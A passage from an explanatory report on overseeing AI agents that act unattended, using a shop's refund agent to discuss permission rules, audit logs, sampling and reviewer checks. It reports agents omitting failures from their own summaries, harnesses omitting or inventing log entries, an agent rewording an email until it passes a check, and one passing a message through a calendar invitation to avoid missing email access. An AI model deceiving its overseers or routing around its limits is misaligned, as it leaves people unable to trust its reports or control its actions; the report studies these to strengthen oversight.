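4. DENY everything else.

If an employee refuses, nobody answers within 24 hours,
or the approval service fails: DENY.
After any denial, cancel held replies on that ticket
and leave it open for staff.
```

This policy checks "ask" rules before "allow" rules, so the agent must ask before issuing a $400 refund even though it has general permission to refund damaged goods. Docker's software checks "allow" rules first, so a general rule allowing refunds would override a rule to ask about large ones.

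Under this policy, the customer with the broken lamp gets her $40 at three in the morning. If the agent confuses the two customers named Maria Lopez and tries to refund order 132, the software denies the refund because that order belongs to the other Maria. The agent can't send a $200 gift card, because the policy doesn't include a gift card tool.

A customer who lies about a broken lamp can still get $40, because none of these rules can show whether it was broken. If the agent approved every such claim, the shop could lose $500 a day, or $15,000 before the permission expired. If the shop can't afford that, it should add a monthly cap or make the permission expire sooner.

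The policy also has to work when other software fails. If the approval service goes down, small refunds continue because they don't need it, while a $400 refund waits for an employee to handle it. If the software can't read the running total, all refunds stop. Some customers will wait longer for their money, but otherwise the agent would keep issuing refunds without tracking their total.

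## What should be recorded and checked afterwards?

The shop's policy can stop a refund on the wrong order, but someone has to review the agent's actions to find out how many customers lied about broken lamps last month. The shop needs separate records of changes to the agent's permission and of the agent's writes to do this.

A log of refunds shows that the agent paid $40 at 3 a.m., but not why the shop had stopped asking an employee first. A record of the agent's settings can show what it could do, but only a record of the run shows what it did, as Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*.

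### Changes to the setting

For each change, the shop should note who made it, which writes it covers, what evidence supported it and when it expires:

```
Change:    refunds for damaged items, up to $50 an order
From/to:   ask -> allow
Made by:   head of support, 30 December 2026, 14:10
Evidence:  300 refund requests chosen at random from
           December, when employees approved each one;
           an auditor found none wrong (model version 4.2)
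Valid:     1 to 30 January 2027
```

The evidence line is the one people are most likely to leave blank. The shop can collect the evidence before it grants the permission, by reviewing the agent's requests while employees still approve each refund. If someone writes only "no problems so far", the head of support will have nothing to compare January's results with when the permission comes up for renewal.

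Permissions sometimes change without anyone at the shop deciding to change them. A software update can change a default, as Claude Code's did in August 2026, or an employee can click "Always allow" to get rid of a prompt. Every night, the shop's software should therefore list the permissions in force, compare them with the approved ones and report any difference.

### What each write's entry needs

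This is the entry for the lamp refund under the January policy:

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | W-20817, 12 January 2027, 03:04:10 | The order of events, and whether an entry is missing |
| Agent | support-agent, acting on its own | Whether the agent or an employee made the refund |
| Department represented | Customer support; the head of support answers for it | Who has to deal with a mistake |
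| Trigger | Ticket 5561, received at 03:02, with a photo of a broken lamp | Whether anyone asked for a refund |
| Tool and arguments | "refund" on the shop's payment server: order 123, item 1, $40, retry key 5561-1 | Whether the order and amount match the ticket |
| Rule | Rule 3, damaged item within 30 days; no approval needed | Whether the agent should have asked |
| Facts behind the decision | Delivered 5 January; order belongs to the ticket's customer; nothing refunded on it before; $120 refunded today | Whether the rule really applied |
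| Versions | Policy 1, model 4.2, agent software 3.8 | Which later writes are comparable |
| Result | The payment company confirmed the refund at 03:04:12 | Whether the money moved |
| Means of undoing it | None through the payment company; an employee can ask the customer to repay $40 | How much the shop could still lose |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a rule depends on something the log doesn't record, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events it contains. Without the delivery date, for example, an auditor couldn't tell whether the lamp refund fell within the 30 days. Policies also change, so *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a study of open agent systems, proposes recording which version of the policy authorised each call.

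The log should also record failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose email fails a policy check. The agent rewrites the email, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent kept rewording it until it got through. According to IMDA, Terminal 3's payroll system records both blocked and completed actions.

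Recording what the model proposed separately from what the software ran also helps, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) does. The shop's agent chooses the order and the amount, and the refund program then looks up the card, so a mistake could occur at either step. In the paper's tests on synthetic data, searching structured fields for particular policy checks returned only relevant entries, while 1.3% of the results from a plain text search were relevant. The full system added 512 bytes and about 48 millionths of a second per event, so storage and speed are poor reasons to leave details out of the log.

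Researchers disagree about whether to store the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record it, including the plans an agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns and some suppliers may forbid customers to log it. The reasoning can help to fix a fault. When Google and the Singapore government tested an agent that filled in applications for social assistance, it often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to include everything it knew. But IMDA warns that the reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did, so the shop shouldn't use it to establish what happened.

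A complete log puts customers at risk because it collects their messages and details in one place. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the contents of each call and makes them unrecoverable after a set period, but keeps the record of each decision. The shop could erase a customer's messages after a year and still show which rule allowed her refund.

### Why the agent can't keep its own log

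The summary an agent usually writes at the end of a task isn't reliable enough to serve as a log. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), Guo, Liu and colleagues gave agents questions about a file and disabled every tool that could read it. Depending on the model, 27.5% to 97.5% of the answers didn't mention the failure. The 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers designed the tasks to provoke this behaviour, so the rates may not apply to current agents in ordinary work. The shop can check the agent's summary against the payment company's response, which will show the error if the refund tool fails and the agent reports a refund anyway.

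The software that runs the agent, often called the harness, can keep a better log because it executes the calls, but it can still leave things out. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, omitted tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and those records showed no sign of a gap.

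Some systems protect a log with a hash chain. Each entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. This doesn't help if the harness itself writes a false entry. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit or invent messages in 28 runs, and its hash chain passed verification every time. Reading the log carefully isn't enough either. The researchers altered one place in each of 115 records and had three people read each copy, altered or clean. By majority vote, the readers noticed 37% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 10% of the clean ones.

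Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. A separate program logged the traffic between the harness and the model, and the processes the harness started. In 84 new runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged nothing in the clean records as invented or altered. The runs were coding tasks of seven minutes or less, so the exact rates may not hold for a support agent.

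The shop already has a second record of its riskiest writes, because the payment company lists every refund and the mail provider lists every email it delivered. Each night, software can compare those lists with the agent's log. The log is incomplete if a refund appears only on the payment company's list, while a refund that appears only in the log may mean a customer is still waiting for her money.

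Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a signed log contains three emails and passes every test for tampering, but the mail system shows four sent from the agent's account. The log may have omitted one, the agent may have sent one by another route, or a person may have used the same account. Giving the agent its own account would at least rule out the last explanation.

Approvals also need an independent record. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's chat window shows that a user confirmed an email, but the server that grants permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. If an employee approves a $400 refund, the approval service should record her name, the order and the amount. The agent then can't use her approval for a different refund or rely on its own claim that she approved one.

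The agent's account should also be unable to edit or delete the log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker who takes over the agent could otherwise erase the evidence. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient. They acknowledge that these measures protect only events that reach the log, so the shop still needs the nightly comparison.

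### What a sample can prove

The shop can't have an employee recheck a thousand writes a day, but she can check some of them. Suppose a share *p* of the writes is bad and she checks *n* of them, chosen at random. The chance that she finds nothing wrong is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of writes are bad, the chance that 300 checks all come out clean is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So 300 clean checks give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to about ten bad writes in every 1,000.

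| Checks, all clean | Highest rate of bad writes still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance that the sample includes an error that occurs once in 1,000 writes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

A sample of 100 would miss the one-in-1,000 error about nine times out of ten.

The formula assumes the checks are independent. Suppose the employee opens 30 tickets and checks ten writes on each. If a mistake usually affects the whole ticket, her sample is effectively closer to 30 checks than 300, and the true rate could be nearly 10%. Choosing 300 writes at random from the whole month avoids this problem, but the result describes only that month. To apply it to the next month, the shop has to assume that the agent and its tickets will stay much the same.

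The count has to start again after a model update, because the 300 clean writes came from the old model and the new one may make more mistakes or different ones. IMDA lists model updates and changes to tools among the events that should trigger a review. At 20 checks a day, the shop needs 15 days to reach 300, so it would never finish if its supplier updated the model every two weeks.

The calculation also assumes that the employee recognises every bad write she sees. If she notices only half of them, the rate of bad writes could still be as high as 2% after 300 clean checks. She does have some advantages over someone approving a write beforehand, because no customer is waiting and she can read the customer's reply.

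A sample of all writes may include very few of the dangerous ones. If a dozen of the shop's thousand writes a day are unattended refunds, 300 random checks would include about four refunds. Even if all four were correct, more than half of all refunds could still be wrong. The shop should sample its replies but check every refund, which is easy at a dozen a day.

A shop should also decide in advance when to stop checking. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that anyone who calls a result "verified" state who checked it, with what evidence and under what stopping rule. An agent with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of getting through an audit of 300 writes with no errors. Over ten such audits, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. A shop that keeps auditing until it gets a clean result is therefore fairly likely to approve an agent that should have failed.

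A second model could check every write and might find rare errors that a sample would miss. But different models often make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which five models each wrote the same program and the majority answer was used. This improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models' mistakes had been independent. So an employee should still check a random sample of the writes that the second model approves.

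### Checking the people who still approve

The shop's employees still approve refunds that bring the total refunded on an order above $50, and their decisions need checking too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising an agent weakens the skills that supervision requires. The more reliable the agent is, the less often an employee works out a refund herself or finds a reason to refuse one. She loses practice and stops expecting mistakes, so she is poorly prepared for a serious one. If developers then train the agent on her approvals, it may learn to write requests that a tired person will accept.

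Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from developers' accounts of their own work. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through many steps while it acts. That seems right for long coding sessions, but less so for checking a single refund against its ticket.

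IMDA suggests tracking the override rate, which is the share of requests that reviewers reject or change. It warns that a low rate may mean reviewers are approving everything, but it can also mean that the agent makes few bad requests. If 1% of an agent's requests are bad, a reviewer who rejects only those will have the same override rate as one who rejects 1% of requests at random and misses almost all the bad ones.

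The shop can tell these cases apart by auditing the refunds the reviewer approved. Suppose she correctly refused ten bad refunds in a month, and a later check of the approved ones finds ten more that she should have refused. She caught half of the bad refunds, which the shop couldn't have learned from the override rate alone.

Response times are also ambiguous, because an experienced employee may be fast and accurate. Mitchell and colleagues treat it as a warning if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if complicated requests take no longer than simple ones. IMDA also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

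Planted errors are a more direct test. The shop could add a fake request to refund order 132 to a ticket about order 123, and set the refund program to block the payment even if the employee approves it. If she misses several, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or more training. Planted errors may also help her stay alert. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes research in which experts became less vigilant because an automated system was reliably right, and regained their vigilance when its reliability varied.

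Measuring one reviewer's catch rate takes many planted errors. If she catches 16 out of 20, her measured rate is 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. In the earlier mass-email example, asking a reviewer was better than withholding the permission only if she caught more than about 60% of errors, so even 16 out of 20 wouldn't quite settle which option is better. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because an employee who catches every $4,000 refund on a $40 lamp may still not notice that the agent has picked the wrong Maria Lopez.

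Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all these measures are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy them without doing the job better. If the shop rewards long reviews, an employee can leave the prompt open without reading it. Little evidence supports any particular threshold. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight is conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks. The shop should tell its staff about the tests and use the results to adjust workloads and screens before using them to judge anyone.

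### When to withdraw the permission

IMDA recommends alerts for events such as attempts at unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may require halting the agent until a person has reviewed them. The shop should set its conditions before it grants the permission, because a manager pleased with the savings may excuse a bad month.

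| Signal | What happens at once | Before the permission returns |
|---|---|---|
| The payment company lists an agent refund that isn't in the log | The agent's refunds stop | Staff trace the refund and close the gap |
| The log stops accepting entries | All writes stop | Logging works again |
| The agent emails one customer's details to another | Every reply needs approval | Staff find the cause and test the fix |
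| The software denies five calls on one ticket in ten minutes | Work on that ticket stops and an employee gets an alert | She reads the ticket |
| A monthly sample of 300 replies contains two or more bad ones | Every reply needs approval | A new sample has fewer than two |
| The supplier changes the model | Refunds and replies need approval | The new model's requests pass the same checks |

The limit of two bad replies is a compromise. If 2% of replies were bad, the shop would withdraw the permission about 98% of the time. If 0.1% were bad, it would still do so about 4% of the time, by chance. A shop that found these pauses too disruptive could raise the limit, but it would also leave more bad agents running.

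Auditing limits the damage only if the shop finds the problem and stops the agent before the harm is done. If the agent starts approving false claims and pays out its full $500 every day, a nightly check would limit the loss to about $500, while a check every two weeks could let it reach $7,000. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too quickly for any audit to save it. Railway's 48-hour window would have left time to cancel the deletion if it had already covered the API. Dayos's biweekly audits are useful for mistakes that the company can still correct when the auditor finds them.

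*Builder, Defender, Breaker* lets agents act without approval, followed by an audit, only when the organisation can reverse the action within a time it can tolerate. The shop can tell whether its checks are fast enough by recording how long each mistake went unnoticed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends reporting this delay by severity, because a short average could hide one serious error that nobody found for a month. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a measure of the effects that remain after recovery. For example, if the agent gives a customer the wrong delivery date, a correction doesn't help her once she has taken the day off work.

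The time needed to stop the agent also matters. An alert is no help if the only person who can act on it is asleep, so the software should apply the restrictions in the table automatically.

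## How do organisations decide whether to enable it?

The owner and head of support at a small shop can decide together whether the agent may issue refunds without asking, but in a large company, the person who wants faster refunds, the person who understands the software and the person who would have to explain a data leak may never have met. IMDA's framework suggests how to divide the decision among them.

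Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), her ministry's announcement, presents it as guidance for organisations that build or buy agents, so companies can choose whether to follow it. On 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published version 1.5, which added case studies, including the one on Dayos's ticket tiers.

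### Who decides, and who investigates

IMDA divides the work among four groups.

| Group | Its main duties | At the lamp shop |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Set goals, decide which uses to permit and what data agents may reach, and set up a way to escalate problems | The owner decides whether an agent may handle refunds at all |
| Product teams | Design, test and monitor the agent, release it in phases and teach people to use it | The developers build the refund program and run the trial |
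| Cybersecurity teams | Set basic safeguards, work out how someone might attack the agent and try those attacks | A contractor tries to get a refund he isn't owed |
| Users | Follow the usage policy, attend training and report faults | Support staff report a wrong refund |

This is only an illustration, since companies organise themselves differently, and it doesn't assign the final decision on any individual permission. The shop's owner might approve "AI for customer support", and a developer might then switch off the prompt that asks for approval before a refund, treating it as a design detail. Both stayed within their duties, but nobody has decided that the shop can afford unattended refunds. One named person should therefore approve each kind of unattended write, and it shouldn't be the person who proposed it.

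Some failures are also not clearly any one team's responsibility. Anthropic (2026) gave examples in its March reply to a consultation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In one, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and emails from a certain person, meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either one. In another, an agent without email access passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Nobody attacked either agent, and both stayed within their permissions.

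Anthropic points out that NIST's guidance defines a security incident as something done "without lawful authority", and that all seven of its examples begin with an attacker. A security team using this definition may not consider the deleted emails its responsibility, and the product team may blame the user's wording. The company should decide in advance who investigates when an agent does harm using permissions it was supposed to have.

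### What four companies allow

The companies in IMDA's case studies draw the line in different places.

| Company | What the agents do | What decides their freedom | What they can't do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSD, a drug company | Help to produce clinical trial protocols and other documents | The agent's level of agency, from one to five | Work at the highest levels until MSD has software that enforces its policies as they run |
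| OCBC, a Singapore bank | Draft memos on the source of a private client's wealth | The task: they may extract, draft and check | Start work unprompted, or decide on credit, risk or accepting a client |
| Tencent, a Chinese technology company | Write, test and deploy code | The project and the type of action | By default, edit files, run commands or make network requests |
| PwC Singapore, a professional services firm | Draft sections of internal reports | The approved use, with a separate duty for each team | Put a draft to use before a person has reviewed it |

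MSD has 75,000 employees and couldn't give every agent a full review, so it assigns each agent a level based on factors such as what the agent may do, which data it can reach and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick process, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those higher up go to the company's software architects, who may also require testing. This saves the reviewers' time for agents that could do the most damage. But it also gives a team in a hurry a reason to understate its agent's autonomy, so reviewers should check the agent's actual permissions before accepting its level.

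Many companies also use agents built into a vendor's software. By default, MSD confines these to the vendor's own platform, reasoning that the vendor has tested the agent there but may not have tested how it acts on another company's system. Under this rule, the agent in the shop's helpdesk software could close tickets but couldn't issue refunds through the payment company. The rule is simple to apply because nobody has to judge each vendor's model. But it doesn't stop every outside write, since the helpdesk agent could still email all the shop's customers from within its own platform.

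OCBC gives its agents no authority to make decisions. At its private bank, they read tax filings, property documents and company reports, then draft a memo that people check and approve. This protects the bank only if the reviewers form their own view, because the agents' draft can still influence the decision. If it leaves out a suspicious property sale, a reviewer who reads the memo without the documents will probably miss the sale too.

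Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, lets a user or an organisation set a default for each project, so a permissive setting that a developer forgets about affects only that project. Tencent suggests looser settings for a prototype that holds no production credentials, and stricter ones for a project with access to secrets or live systems.

Permission to edit files ends with the session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent, even though commands can usually do more damage. To compensate, Tencent monitors for suspicious commands and asks the user again when it finds one, even if they have already approved that kind of command.

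CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, a command saves a compressed copy of a whole database, and the explanation describes this as "a read-only operation". The command does leave the original database unchanged, but a user who relied on the explanation might not consider that somebody now has to protect a second copy of all the data.

PwC Singapore assigns its duties most explicitly. A "use case owner" confirms the business need for the system and remains accountable for its responsible use. A technology risk team advises on controls. The team that builds the system also monitors it and manages model updates, so employees don't have to work out whether a new model behaves differently. The people who use the drafts check them. IMDA's account lists the roles but not who holds them, so a company copying the scheme should also record who holds each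 one. Otherwise, the owner may change jobs and leave nobody accountable for the agent.

All of this comes from the companies' own accounts, in a publication meant to collect good practice. None of the four companies gives an error rate, describes an incident or says how many proposals its reviewers have turned down. The cases are useful models for organising the decision, but they give little evidence that one arrangement prevents more harm than another.

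They also can't show what is typical. No 2026 survey with published methods appears to count how many firms let agents write to outside systems unattended. The closest evidence comes from individual companies, such as two customers that Anthropic chose to feature. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, according to Anthropic. At Gusto, the automatic reviewer had blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May.

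### Six steps from proposal to permission

Turning off an approval prompt can take one click, but IMDA treats a change in an agent's autonomy, like a switch to a new model, as a material change that may need a full governance review. None of the published cases describes a complete process for deciding on such a change, but together they suggest six steps.

| Step | What happens | Evidence needed before the next step |
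|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | A named owner asks for one kind of write | How the work goes now, including its cost and error rate, and what the agent would improve |
| 2. Risk assessment | Someone other than the owner examines the write | The worst plausible loss, who would bear it, how to undo it, and everything the agent's credential permits |
| 3. Supervised trial | The agent requests the write and an employee approves or rejects every one | A separate check of a random sample, and tests in which the limits block forbidden writes |
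| 4. Limited release | The agent writes unattended for a few users or in low-risk systems | A complete log, customers' complaints, and the time staff took to notice and stop each mistake |
| 5. Review | The approver compares the results with targets set before the trial | The error rate and its margin of uncertainty, the real saving, and a signed acceptance of the remaining risk |
| 6. Wider permission | The company adds users, amounts or systems one at a time | The same results under the new conditions, and a date when the permission expires |

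The owner should measure the current error rate before the agent changes anything, so that the review can establish whether the agent has reduced or increased errors. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong has halved the shop's error rate if employees had been getting 2% wrong, but has raised it tenfold if they had been getting 0.1% wrong.

During the trial, the shop should also try to make the agent break its limits. City Developments, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel Engineering do this with an internal agent that answers business questions. The testers used seven accounts with different access rights across four business areas. From an account limited to one area, they asked increasingly indirect questions about another, such as a hotel's revenue. They then compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts to see whether anything had leaked. The shop's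 contractor could ask for a refund on another customer's order, first openly and then indirectly, and check that the refund program refuses.

A single test isn't enough, because the same agent can respond differently to the same request. If it attempts a forbidden refund in 10% of runs, one run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, ten runs have about a 35% chance, and thirty have about a 4% chance. IMDA therefore recommends repeating tests with small variations.

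Most of the evidence on accuracy should come from the trial, because evidence accumulates slowly in a limited release. If the shop's agent requests a dozen small refunds a day, a trial covering all of them produces 300 in 25 days. If the shop skips the trial and releases the agent unattended on 10% of tickets, the same 300 refunds take 250 days, and the shop will probably make its decision before it has enough evidence.

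A limited release is still necessary because some problems appear only when nobody approves the write. During the trial, an employee would probably notice if the agent requested the same refund twice after a lost connection, but without that check both refunds could go through. Customers who lie about broken lamps may also become bolder once refunds arrive within seconds.

Organisations have limited their early releases in different ways. In October 2025, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced two coding assistants for its own employees only. Employees could use the assistants only on lower-risk systems and couldn't connect them to MCP servers. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and a list of approved servers. By mid-2026 it was starting to extend the tools to other agencies, with vendors and contractors to follow. Anthropic first released Claude in Chrome,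 an agent that works in a web browser, to about a thousand subscribers, and added safeguards based on their experience before offering it to all paying users.

It helps to widen one limit at a time. If the shop raises the refund ceiling, adds a second agent and switches models in the same week, and complaints then double, it won't know which change to reverse.

The review must be able to end in a refusal, and the approver signs the decision so that it is clear who made it. If the shop wrote down before the trial that it would accept at most one wrong refund in 300, the approver can check whether the trial stayed within that limit. IMDA advises organisations to accept that some risk always remains and to decide whether they can tolerate it.

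### When the vendor moves first

A company can't complete these steps if a software update turns the setting on before the company has started them. Anthropic gave customers on Claude Code's Team plan one week's notice before auto mode became their default in August 2026. Enterprise customers had at least six weeks because Anthropic initially kept auto mode opt-in for them, "giving admins time to review the change".

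Six weeks is enough for a 25-day supervised trial and a short review, but hardly enough for a limited release as well. A week is too short even for the trial. Administrators on the Team plan could keep the old default, but they first had to hear about the change and understand it. Smaller companies are less likely to have someone whose job is to follow such changes, so the extra time would have helped them at least as much as the large ones.

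### Should people approve every action or only the important ones?

NIST opened the same consultation on 8 January with its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these concerns are holding back adoption. The responses differ more on how much a person should approve.

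Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve every action removes much of the benefit of using an agent. It would keep approval of single actions as a backstop and rely more on other checks. The user would review a plan before the agent starts, and the agent would ask when it is unsure and point out actions that can't be undone. Anthropic reports that Claude asks for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate on the simplest. But an agent won't ask when it is wrong and confident, as it may be if it confuses two customers named Maria Lopez.

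Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and agents, suggests that users say how much risk they accept and that the agent ask only when an action exceeds that level (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*). The agent would also send regular summaries of what it had done, and fixed rules would block some actions whatever the model decided. Microsoft likewise argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

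CCC and CRA (2026), two bodies that represent computing researchers, put more weight on compulsory review. They asked NIST to turn "human-in-the-loop" into specific, testable practices. For coding agents, these would include named human roles, a review or approval stage for the code an agent contributes, and criteria for when oversight is good enough.

These positions are closer than they look, because they concern different units of work. A coding agent might run 200 commands without asking and then submit one change for a colleague to review. This avoids 200 prompts and still satisfies a rule that people must approve every contribution. It works because, if the agent stays in its workspace, nothing outside changes until the colleague accepts the code. Each of the shop's refunds, however, takes effect as soon as the payment company receives it, so any approval has to come before the agent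 sends it.

The harder disagreement is over whether anyone can tell in advance which actions are important. It's easy to check an amount of money against a limit, but a risk score based only on the command would miss an agent cancelling the wrong person's computing job.

Even a good filter leaves the reviewer with mostly harmless requests. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them are harmful. The filter flags nine of the ten, plus about 200 (2%) of the harmless ones. The reviewer sees about 209 requests instead of 10,000, but about 96% of them are harmless, and she may get into the habit of approving them. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in detectors for prompt injection. Asking only about important actions therefore reduces the reviewer's work much more reliably than it improves her attention.

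Li and colleagues also suggest that agents could use a user's past approvals to learn when to ask. That seems risky if the user was approving out of habit. The testers in Anthropic's study approved about 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so an agent trained on their approvals would learn not to ask about such commands.

A company shouldn't let users alone decide when an agent must ask for approval. An employee who raises her limit to avoid prompts saves herself time, but the company and its customers bear the loss if the agent makes a mistake. IMDA suggests letting users add their own boundaries to the organisation's. The employee could then choose to review every refund above $20, but couldn't remove the company's rule that refunds above $50 need approval.

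Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity all sell agents, and they benefit if customers let those agents do more. Good evidence still supports their argument that reviewers get tired, but the evidence that fewer prompts would fix the problem is much weaker. Limiting what the agent can reach is often better than either requiring approval or removing it. Anthropic notes that an agent inside a tight boundary can work more freely, because the boundary provides some of the protection that approval otherwise would. GovTech found this in practice and let its developers run agents in sandboxes, where some commands no longer needed approval.

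### Who is legally responsible?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them, stop them, and disregard, override or reverse what they produce. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

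The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that sorts job applications probably is. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so monitoring and a stop button may be enough for some systems. They would work poorly for an agent that sends rejection emails unattended, because an applicant could accept another job before the employer reverses its decision.

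A Canadian case suggests that an organisation may have to pay when its automated system misleads a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a customer whose grandmother had died that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

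The tribunal handles small claims, and its decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere. The chatbot also only gave information, while an agent can move money or delete records. But if the shop's agent emails a customer to promise a refund she isn't owed, the shop would be unwise to count on blaming the software. It might recover the money from the company that supplied the agent if their contract allows it. IMDA advises organisations to spell out each side's duties on security, performance and data protection in these contracts, and to reconsider the deployment if the contract leaves gaps they can't accept.
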